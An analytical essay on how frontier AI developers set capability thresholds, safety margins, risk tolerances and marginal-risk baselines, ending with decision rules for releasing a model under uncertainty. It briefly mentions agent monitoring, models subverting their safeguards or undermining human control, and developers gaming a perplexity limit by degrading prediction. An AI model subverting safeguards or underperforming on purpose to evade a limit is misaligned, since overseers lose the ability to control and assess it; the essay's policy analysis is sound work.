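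OpenAI applied the rule to Critical, its most serious cybersecurity threshold, in August 2026. This level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It moved work on Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor every use of it as an agent. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. The monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covered, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

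OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. The rule had triggered the stricter controls more than three weeks earlier. It worked as intended in this case, but one case can't show how often the rule triggers those controls for models that don't meet the threshold.

### Where the reversal stops

The rule is weaker as written than as applied in the Astra case. OpenAI describes what it has done "out of an abundance of caution", which does not commit it to doing the same next time. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, if a model stays below the chosen scores on the automated tests, the OpenAI committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. That comes close to treating a low score as the upper limit of the model's ability. The final decision is a "holistic judgment", so the committee also decides how much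 evidence is enough to rule out a capability.

OpenAI's own language isn't consistent either. Its *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". The phrase makes sense for comparing the settings that customers can choose, but the result isn't an upper bound on what an attacker could do with better tools.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer must judge whether its safeguards work, and the evidence for this has a more basic limit. Much like the evidence that a model lacks an ability, it shows only that people tried to break the safeguards and failed. OpenAI can't rule out that somebody will find a jailbreak, so if it applied the same standard to safeguards as to abilities, it could never release a model above a threshold. Instead, it requires only that the committee be "confident" that the safeguards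 are sufficient. Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty. It expects to keep meeting its own standard for known biological and chemical weapons but can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

The other two developers also have versions of the reversed burden. In 2024 Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its thresholds, though its 2026 rewrite put more weight on periodic reports about overall risk. Google uses one in its definition of the level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

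### When every model is over the line

A capability threshold helps sort models only while some are below it. OpenAI treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, all three models in the new family, Sol, Terra and Luna, have the High label in both biology and cybersecurity, so the label no longer shows which of them is the most dangerous. OpenAI still distinguished between them when it adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities, but it did so by judgement within the High category.

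A developer that follows a cannot-rule-out rule treats a model as above a capability threshold unless it can rule out that the model has the dangerous capability. Models are classified as above the threshold sooner under this rule, because tests can rarely show that a strong model lacks the capability. A developer that applies the rule strictly will soon have to classify all its models as above the threshold.

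Critical was the last remaining cybersecurity level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached it and that the company released the model under additional safeguards. A successor with twice the ability would get the same label. The framework requires a halt at Critical only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it sets no higher level at which OpenAI would have to stop.

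Adding a higher threshold works only as long as people can describe a worse ability and test for it. A level above Critical would be hard to define, because the Critical description already includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack with no human help.

Developers are also moving from thresholds towards arguments that a model is safe. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy matched each capability level to a set of protections and committed the company to pause if they weren't ready. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models and prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue. Google already requires a safety case at its higher levels. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of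 reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It presents full safety cases as a goal.

A safety case can distinguish between two models on the same side of a threshold, because it has to address what each one can do and how well its safeguards hold. But it loses some of the advance commitment. A developer sets a threshold before seeing the results, but writes much of the safety case afterwards, when it has a model to sell. Without outside review, the developer also decides whether its own argument is adequate. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

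### The European code and its safety margin

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, makes capability thresholds part of a legal regime. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must set measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The tiers are defined by what a model can do, and may also take into account its behavioural tendencies or estimates of risk. The developer decides what counts as an acceptable risk, but it must explain how it uses the tiers to make that judgment and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

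The requirement for a tier that no model has reached addresses the problem of a threshold that every model has passed. In OpenAI's May version of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the top cybersecurity tier has the same description as Critical. Once Astra met that description, the framework had no unreached cybersecurity tier, so OpenAI would have to write one.

The code also requires a safety margin, and the margin has to cover uncertainty of three kinds:

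- **The source of the risk.** A model may become more capable after the assessment, for example through new tools.
- **The assessment.** Testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, and similar assessments may have been wrong before.
- **The safeguards.** People may get round them or switch them off, and a model may subvert them.

The code calls for an "appropriate" margin but gives no method for calculating one. Anthropic's first policy used a fixed sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer confidently.

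Suppose a developer sets a limit at a time horizon of 100 hours and will next test its models in six months. If horizons double every four months, they will grow 2.8-fold by then. If better elicitation could also double the measured horizon, the combined factor is 5.7, and the developer should act when a model reaches about 18 hours. But if horizons double every two months and better elicitation could quadruple the measured horizon, the combined factor is 32, and the developer should act at about three hours. Neither set of assumptions is outlandish, yet the margins they require differ by a factor of almost six.

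The margin for safeguards can't be set on a scale of the model's abilities. If a filter that should stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests stops only 95 per cent, five times as many get through. That is an error in the residual risk, and moving a limit on the model's abilities doesn't correct it. A developer needs separate margins for abilities and for safeguards, and a way to combine them into a judgement about harm. OpenAI's published example of a safety margin is the cannot-rule-out rule, which mostly covers errors in testing.

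A developer can use its past errors to estimate how large a safety margin should be. Suppose it has assessed ten models and later discovered how far each assessment was too low. If the next error comes from the same process, it has a 1 in 11 chance of being larger than all ten, so a margin equal to the largest past error would fail about 9 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 1 per cent would require 99 past assessments. No developer has that many for comparable frontier models, and one that did would still have to assume that errors in assessing the new model arise in the same way as past errors. The method can still show that a margin is too small, because a margin smaller than an error the developer has already made is hard to defend.

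Google's approach seems more workable because it ties the margin to the timing of the next test. Google sets an "alert threshold" to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can lower the alert threshold or test more often. In the example above, with horizons doubling every four months, testing every three months instead of every six would cut the allowance for growth from a factor of 2.8 to 1.7. The weak point is that Google may reset its own alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. A reset is reasonable if the original threshold was badly placed.

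### Ability is not the same as risk

Critics object that capability thresholds are only a proxy for risk. Suppose one user in a million wants to make a biological weapon, and a model with no safeguards would give each of them a 1 per cent chance of success. If the model were released to 100 million people, it would reach 100 would-be attackers and lead to one expected attack. If it were released to 1,000 ordinary users, the expected number of attacks would be 0.00001. The model has the same capability in both cases and so meets the same threshold, but the risk differs by a factor of 100,000.

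Developers can reasonably reply that they can measure an ability before release but can't count attackers who haven't yet tried. A threshold only determines when a fuller analysis has to begin, and that analysis can include how many people will have access. The factors Google says it considers include the scope of a release and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

The reply is unconvincing because the fuller analysis ends in phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "an acceptable level" rather than a criterion. Collman and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained in 2025 that few developers state the residual risk they accept, and newer documents only partly address this complaint. In its policy, Anthropic now promises regular reports on the risk that remains after safeguards and on whether the benefits justify it. These reports improve disclosure,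 but they don't limit how much risk the company may accept.

### Abilities that nobody listed

A developer can set a threshold only for an ability that someone has thought of. OpenAI narrows the list further by fully tracking only the abilities it can measure. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research, partly because it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion from its framework altogether because the risks didn't fit its criteria. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, brought manipulation back in 2026 but without worked-out tiers. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with manipulation.

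Defenders can point out that these lists are open to revision. OpenAI keeps research categories for dangers it can't yet measure, including a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, and Google continues to look for new areas of severe risk. General precautions such as monitoring may also catch dangers that no threshold describes. But after a security incident and the first findings on Astra, OpenAI concluded, much as critics had before it, that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

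SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has published the most detailed grading of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

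SaferAI graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. SaferAI staff also wrote the framework by Campos and colleagues, which has the same four parts, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's own approach. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions SaferAI graded. Even allowing for these limitations, the highest-scoring company earned only about a third of the available marks, on criteria that largely describe ordinary practice elsewhere.

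### Limits on general capability

A developer could limit general capability if thresholds miss abilities that nobody has listed. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a similar proposal on 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

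Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th of N fragments, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct fragment of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum. This approach is attractive because no one has to imagine a particular danger in advance. If better prediction comes with greater general ability, the minimum would also limit abilities that no one has listed.

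Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

His objections seem strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without lowering its perplexity on ordinary text, and better scaffolds don't change perplexity either. A developer could stay above the floor while its models became considerably more dangerous. Cheating would also be easier than on most tests, since a company that wants a worse score only has to make its model predict text slightly less well. A combination of measures might be harder to evade, but each would need its own limit,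 and developers would still have to decide what level of general ability is too risky without knowing which dangerous abilities come with it.

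## Limits stated as a probability of harm or as an increase over a baseline

A capability threshold doesn't specify how much harm a developer is prepared to risk. Some researchers want developers to state this directly, as a probability and an amount of damage. Many developers have instead begun to ask how much danger a new model adds to what already exists. The answer depends heavily on what they compare the model with.

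### Limits on the risk itself

One possible risk threshold is that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits of this kind more principled than capability thresholds, because such limits refer to the harm that people want to prevent. The main drawback is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. If the evidence is compatible with an increase of anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, a developer that wants to release its model can choose assumptions that put the estimate under the limit.

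Koessler and colleagues therefore advise developers to use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A developer should set its risk thresholds first, use them to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it decides about a particular model. OpenAI almost certainly didn't work in this order, because it attached nearly the same capability thresholds to two very different definitions of severe harm. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates improved, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set them.

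Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, they would usually limit the increase in risk, and they want that increase measured in absolute terms. They point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### From a tolerance to measurements

Campos and colleagues propose connecting such a limit to things engineers can measure. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, tracks how dangerous the model is. A key control indicator, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter stops, tracks how well the safeguards work. Once a model reaches a given score, its safeguards must reach a matching level, and development stops if they can't.

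The tolerance, the score and the strength of the safeguards are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. If a developer tolerates $50 million of expected harm a year, and a model with a certain score would cause $1 billion without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent 95 per cent of it. A stronger model that would cause $5 billion needs safeguards that prevent 99 per cent. If the best available safeguards prevent only 98 per cent, the developer can't release any model that would cause more than $2.5 billion without them. Campos and colleagues think developers are typically in this last position, because they have few safeguards against the gravest risks and can mostly adjust only the model's capabilities.

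The scheme depends on converting a test score into an amount of harm. If the model in the example would actually cause $2 billion of harm, the same safeguards would leave $100 million, twice the tolerance, while both indicators still looked satisfactory. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to estimate the conversion. For instance, a panel might judge which security task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points.

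An explicit tolerance at least gives outsiders a figure to dispute. One example is a yearly chance of no more than 10 per cent that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A country that faced a 10 per cent risk every year would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one such attack within a decade. Many people would probably reject the limit after doing this calculation, which they could not do with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

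### Attempts to calculate the risk from cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt so far comes from a project led by SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded the companies' frameworks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each they estimated

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

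To estimate the chance of success, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, to divide an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The attack works only if every step does, so the model multiplies together the chance of each step, given that the step before it succeeded. Small gains at each step therefore compound. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance at each of five steps succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, and raising each chance to 70 per cent increases this to about 17 per cent.

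The baseline figures came mostly from data that predate widespread use of AI by criminals. The researchers then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given problem from one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Nine of the 43 security experts invited agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers with one another and revised them.

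This took so long that the nine experts covered only one kind of attack, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine models, with the largest proportional increase in phishing. Expected harm fell in the models of espionage and of ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. The two decreases may therefore be due as much to the method as to any hindrance to attackers.

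On the one attack that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities but very different estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers. The humans also disagreed more among themselves about quantities as the AI became more capable, so the estimates are least certain for the models that matter most. Their average lay above the middle half of the distribution because a few very high values dominated it. A limit on expected harm would depend largely on whether the developer took those values seriously.

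Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions for now. They published the figures so that specialists can see which factor they disagree about, an advantage over a verbal rating. But they assumed in their models that attackers have full use of a system's dangerous abilities, so the results are estimates of inherent risk. A developer would still have to estimate how much of that risk its safeguards prevent before comparing the remainder with a limit.

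*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the effect of different kinds of release. It calculates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. The calculation starts from worldwide damage of $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying only that starting figure across its interval changes the result from about $14 billion to $136 billion, and the researchers chose the other inputs themselves.

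Even so, the estimate may be good enough for a decision about public access. The researchers compared the estimated harm with $1 billion, the sum in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, although the law applies it to a single incident. The harm from public access exceeds that sum across the whole interval, so the conclusion would fail only if their other assumptions were also far too pessimistic. The estimate can't settle whether giving access only to vetted customers would keep the harm below $1 billion. Vetting would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release allows, and nobody has published the measurements that would show whether it does. The researchers produced no figure for biological weapons because the evidence was too thin.

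Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the probability of harm directly, without modelling it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk, if current trends continued. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks overlap. It would be at least 85 per cent if the 18 risks were independent, but could be as low as 10 per cent if the experts had the same few disasters in mind each time. A developer that sets a separate limit for each area has the same difficulty working out the total risk, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly leave out how to combine the risks.

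### An estimate is no firmer than the argument behind it

Some safety arguments arrive at extremely small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why one should rarely take such a figure at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The probability that a decision maker needs is

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

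Imagine a safety case that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its reviewers think there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(harm) = (0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001

The safety case supports a probability of harm no lower than about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure it states. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility of a flaw in the case, so refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would make no practical difference.

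A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers escape retraction. They also examined the safety argument for the RHIC, an American particle collider that some people feared might produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The argument used about 30 steps to show that the risk was below two in a billion a year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3 per cent.

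After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the safety argument that the original reviewers had missed. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but anyone alive to consider the question would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous the universe was. The corrected analysis still gave a very low risk.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole created by the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Even if the physicist's argument had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one in a million chance of disaster, the total probability would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

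Doubt about the argument raises a stated risk of one in a billion. A flawed argument might also overstate the risk, but an estimate that low has almost no room to fall. A small chance of error hardly changes a stated risk of 10 per cent. The formula therefore matters much more when a developer claims its model is almost perfectly safe than when an expert thinks it fairly dangerous.

Another objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to end the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to do so. A developer can't use this reply for a model that may help people make weapons, because that is a plausible way for the model to cause harm.

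A second, independent safety argument can greatly reduce the risk. If each of two arguments has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed in only one case in 10,000. The risk in the example then drops to about one in 10 million. But if half of the flaws that defeat the first argument also defeat the second, the risk drops only to one in 200,000. Two arguments about an AI model could easily share a flaw, for instance by relying on the same test of what the model can do.

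### The at-least-as-good rule

Setting a limit by comparison with something familiar avoids the need for an absolute figure. European transport regulation uses a French principle called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a new system must not introduce more risk than the state of the art. A new metro line, for example, would have to be at least as safe as comparable lines already in service.

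The word "overall" suggests that one risk may rise if another falls. A related principle, "globally at least equivalent", allows a new danger if the designers reduce other risks by at least as much. A driverless train might add a risk of software failure but remove a larger risk of human error. An AI developer could similarly argue that its model helps defenders more than attackers. Anterola and colleagues tested a limited version of this idea by assuming that defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the extra harm from phishing and other mass-market attacks. Their estimate of the harm fell from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion a year, so on their assumptions the model would still hurt security more than it helped.

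GAMAB suits transport because the old line has an accident record and a passenger can't ride both lines at once. The standard also can't weaken over time, since each system has to be at least as safe as those before it. But a new AI model may have abilities for which no earlier system provides a record. People may also keep using older models, so the new model's risk can add to theirs.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

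AI developers make a looser comparison using marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses heightened marginal risk to help decide which dangers a safety framework should cover. The basic idea is reasonable, because withholding a model protects nobody if the model provides only information that people could find just as easily in a library.

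Unlike GAMAB, marginal risk doesn't rule out an increase, and developers don't agree on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes the AI already available. This choice can decide the result. If there would be 100 serious attacks a year without AI, 180 with existing models and 190 once the new model is added, the new model's marginal risk is 90 attacks a year compared with no AI, but 10 compared with existing models.

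The choice between these two kinds of limit matters more with every release. The table shows a hypothetical case in which developers accept any model that adds no more than 10 per cent to the current level of risk, and each new model adds exactly that much.

| Releases so far | Increase reported for the latest release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |
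| 10 | 10% | 159% |

If each release raises the risk by 10 per cent over the previous one, the risk after ten releases is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level, even though every release met the 10 per cent limit. A developer that applied the same limit to a fixed baseline would have refused the second release. Measuring the increases in absolute terms slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If each release added 10 per cent of the original risk, the total would still double after ten releases. To stop the drift, developers would need to limit the cumulative increase.

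### Anthropic's change of policy

Comparisons with competitors became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to GovAI, the new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards could not keep the risk at an acceptable level. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends to the whole industry. It moved protection against model theft by the most capable states to the recommendations. Anthropic would adopt stronger measures of this sort if other companies did or if it had a clear lead.

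Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on all frontier developers, so whether it makes sense for one to stop depends on what the others do. If Anthropic stopped while the rest continued, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

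The old promise always had exceptions. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards that it might strengthen, instead of strong ones that it might relax if its rivals had none.

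GovAI's researchers worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They accept that the collective action problem is real but argue that Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation, since on its own reasoning nothing else would solve the problem.

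Other critics reject the comparison itself. A company may reason that attackers would otherwise use a rival's model, so weakening its own safeguards would not change the total risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* shows that this holds only under certain conditions. For example, harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, whatever other companies do. One company lowering its standards can also prompt several others to lower theirs at once. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each developer might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to do so.

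Anthropic's regular risk reports cover both overall and marginal risk, and decisions that rest partly on marginal risk need extra approval. Anthropic can therefore tell the public that the industry's total risk is too high while going ahead with a release. This is better than reporting only the marginal risk. But GovAI's researchers doubt that such a report would cause nearly as much alarm as an actual pause, and its readers cannot stop the release.

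### Adding up what each company accepts

Marginal risk figures can mislead even if every company calculates them correctly. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and criminals use them for a combined 100 attacks a year. If either company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to the other and the number of attacks would stay the same. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, yet the two models together make 100 attacks possible. This supports Anthropic's point that one company achieves little by stopping alone. It also means a low marginal risk can't show that the public should accept the total risk.

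*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one company's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter countered with the case of three developers that each independently have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is then 99.2 per cent, and it would still be 96 per cent if one of them stopped, so each developer's marginal risk is just 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. But this example hardly justifies using marginal risk as a criterion, because each company looks safer the more dangerous its rivals are.

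When independent risks are small, the combined risk is close to their sum. If ten companies each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 9.6 per cent, and one company's withdrawal would remove 0.9 percentage points of it. A limit for the whole industry, which is how Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance (the total risk that society will accept from AI systems), could therefore be divided into shares. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year and ten companies, each could have 1 in 10,000. A company that released five models a year would have about 1 in 50,000 for each. An eleventh company would push the total over the limit unless it took part of the others' shares. No company can make this division for itself, because it doesn't control how many competitors it has or how often they release models.

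The companies acknowledge that their safeguards depend on one another's. In its framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Google describes its safeguards as effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. The lowest cybersecurity threshold would require stronger safeguards for any model that completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network even once in a fixed number of attempts.

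Two models released in April 2026 did so, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two attempts out of ten and Mythos Preview in three out of ten at first and six out of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards, but Anthropic's had no cyber threshold, so it required nothing specific for Mythos Preview, the stronger model. A shared minimum would have applied the same requirements to both, but no regulator can enforce one yet, and California penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks. A shared minimum also wouldn't cap the total risk, which would still grow with each additional company that met it.

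## Choosing when probabilities cannot be estimated

Most of the criteria described so far depend on how likely harm is. Under deep uncertainty, a developer may have no estimate that anyone else would accept, but it still has to decide what to do with its model. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which can lead to different choices even in a simple example.

### Four ways to release one model

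Suppose a developer suspects that its new model has a latent capability, one that tests have not revealed, to attack industrial control systems. The developer can hold the model back, give access to vetted customers, sell access to everyone, or publish the weights. The table shows what each option is worth to everyone affected, in £ million, compared with holding the model back.

| Option | Capability absent | Capability present |
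|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access | 40 | −20 |
| General access | 100 | −1,900 |
| Open weights | 120 | −9,880 |

General access, for example, brings £100 million of benefits whether or not the capability is present, but also causes £2 billion of harm if it is.

Decision theorists agree that one should discard a dominated option, meaning one for which some other option is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. Here all four remain, because each step towards wider release makes the outcome better if the capability is absent and worse if it is present.

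If the developer knew the probability p that the capability is present, it could compare average payoffs:

- vetted access: 40 − 60p
- general access: 100 − 2,000p
- open weights: 120 − 10,000p

Releasing open weights has the highest average if p is below 0.25 per cent, general access from there to about 3.1 per cent, and vetted access up to about 67 per cent. Above that, the developer should hold the model back. Three experts who put p at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent respectively would therefore each recommend a different release.

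A traditional way to set p, associated with the mathematician Laplace, is to treat the possibilities as equally likely. With p at 50 per cent, the developer would choose vetted access. But suppose it divides "present" into three equally harmful versions of the capability, for attacking power stations, waterworks and railways. Three of the four possibilities now count as "present", so p rises to 75 per cent and the developer should hold back, even though it has learned nothing new.

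### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, the decision maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes in the example are 0, −20, −1,900 and −9,880, so the developer holds the model back.

In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) called this version of the rule "utterly untenable" for statistics because it can make evidence worthless. In his example, a man about to climb a ladder wonders if it is defective. A new ladder costs little compared with the harm a fall would do. If he follows maximin, he throws the old ladder away however many tests suggest it is sound.

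The developer is in the same position. Suppose it has an excellent test, which misses the capability one time in 100 and gives a false alarm one time in ten. It could plan to sell general access after a clean result and hold back after an alarm. If the capability is present, the 1 per cent chance of a miss gives this plan an average loss of £19 million. That is worse than the zero from always holding back, so under maximin the developer holds back whatever the test shows.

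Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, criticised maximin more broadly. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, the New Yorker must take the bad job under maximin, however safe the flight and however good the job in Chicago. Harsanyi thought it extremely irrational to let a choice depend entirely on a possible disaster, however improbable one thinks it is. He conceded that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would lead to much the same ones.

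Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to work out what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls defended the rule only for cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could suffer an intolerable outcome under the other options. The traveller to Chicago meets none of these conditions. Plane crash rates, for example, are easy to look up. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement was moral and that Rawls made no mistake in decision theory, since he excluded probabilities to express ideals such as reciprocity between people.

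Moehler's point gives maximin some force for AI, because most of the people who would suffer the worst outcome never agreed to the gamble. But Rawls's conditions for using maximin hold in only part of the example. A loss of £9.88 billion from attacks on power stations could well be intolerable, which is a good reason to reject open weights even without an estimate of its probability. The worst outcome of vetted access is a loss of £20 million, and a developer that gives up £40 million to avoid any chance of that loss is too cautious in much the same way as Harsanyi's New Yorker.

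Maximin can also let a trivial difference decide the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a disaster in which every option does badly. If a rival's model would cause £5 billion of damage whatever the developer did, and vetted access would add £1 million, a developer following maximin would withhold its model to avoid the extra £1 million, even if vetted access were far better in every other case.

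### Minimax regret

Savage proposed comparing each outcome with the best the decision maker could have achieved in the same circumstances. The shortfall is called regret. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if absent | Regret if present | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Vetted access | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| General access | 20 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
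| Open weights | 0 | 9,880 | 9,880 |

The developer chooses vetted access. Holding back would waste £120 million if the model turned out to be harmless, so it now counts as a possible mistake.

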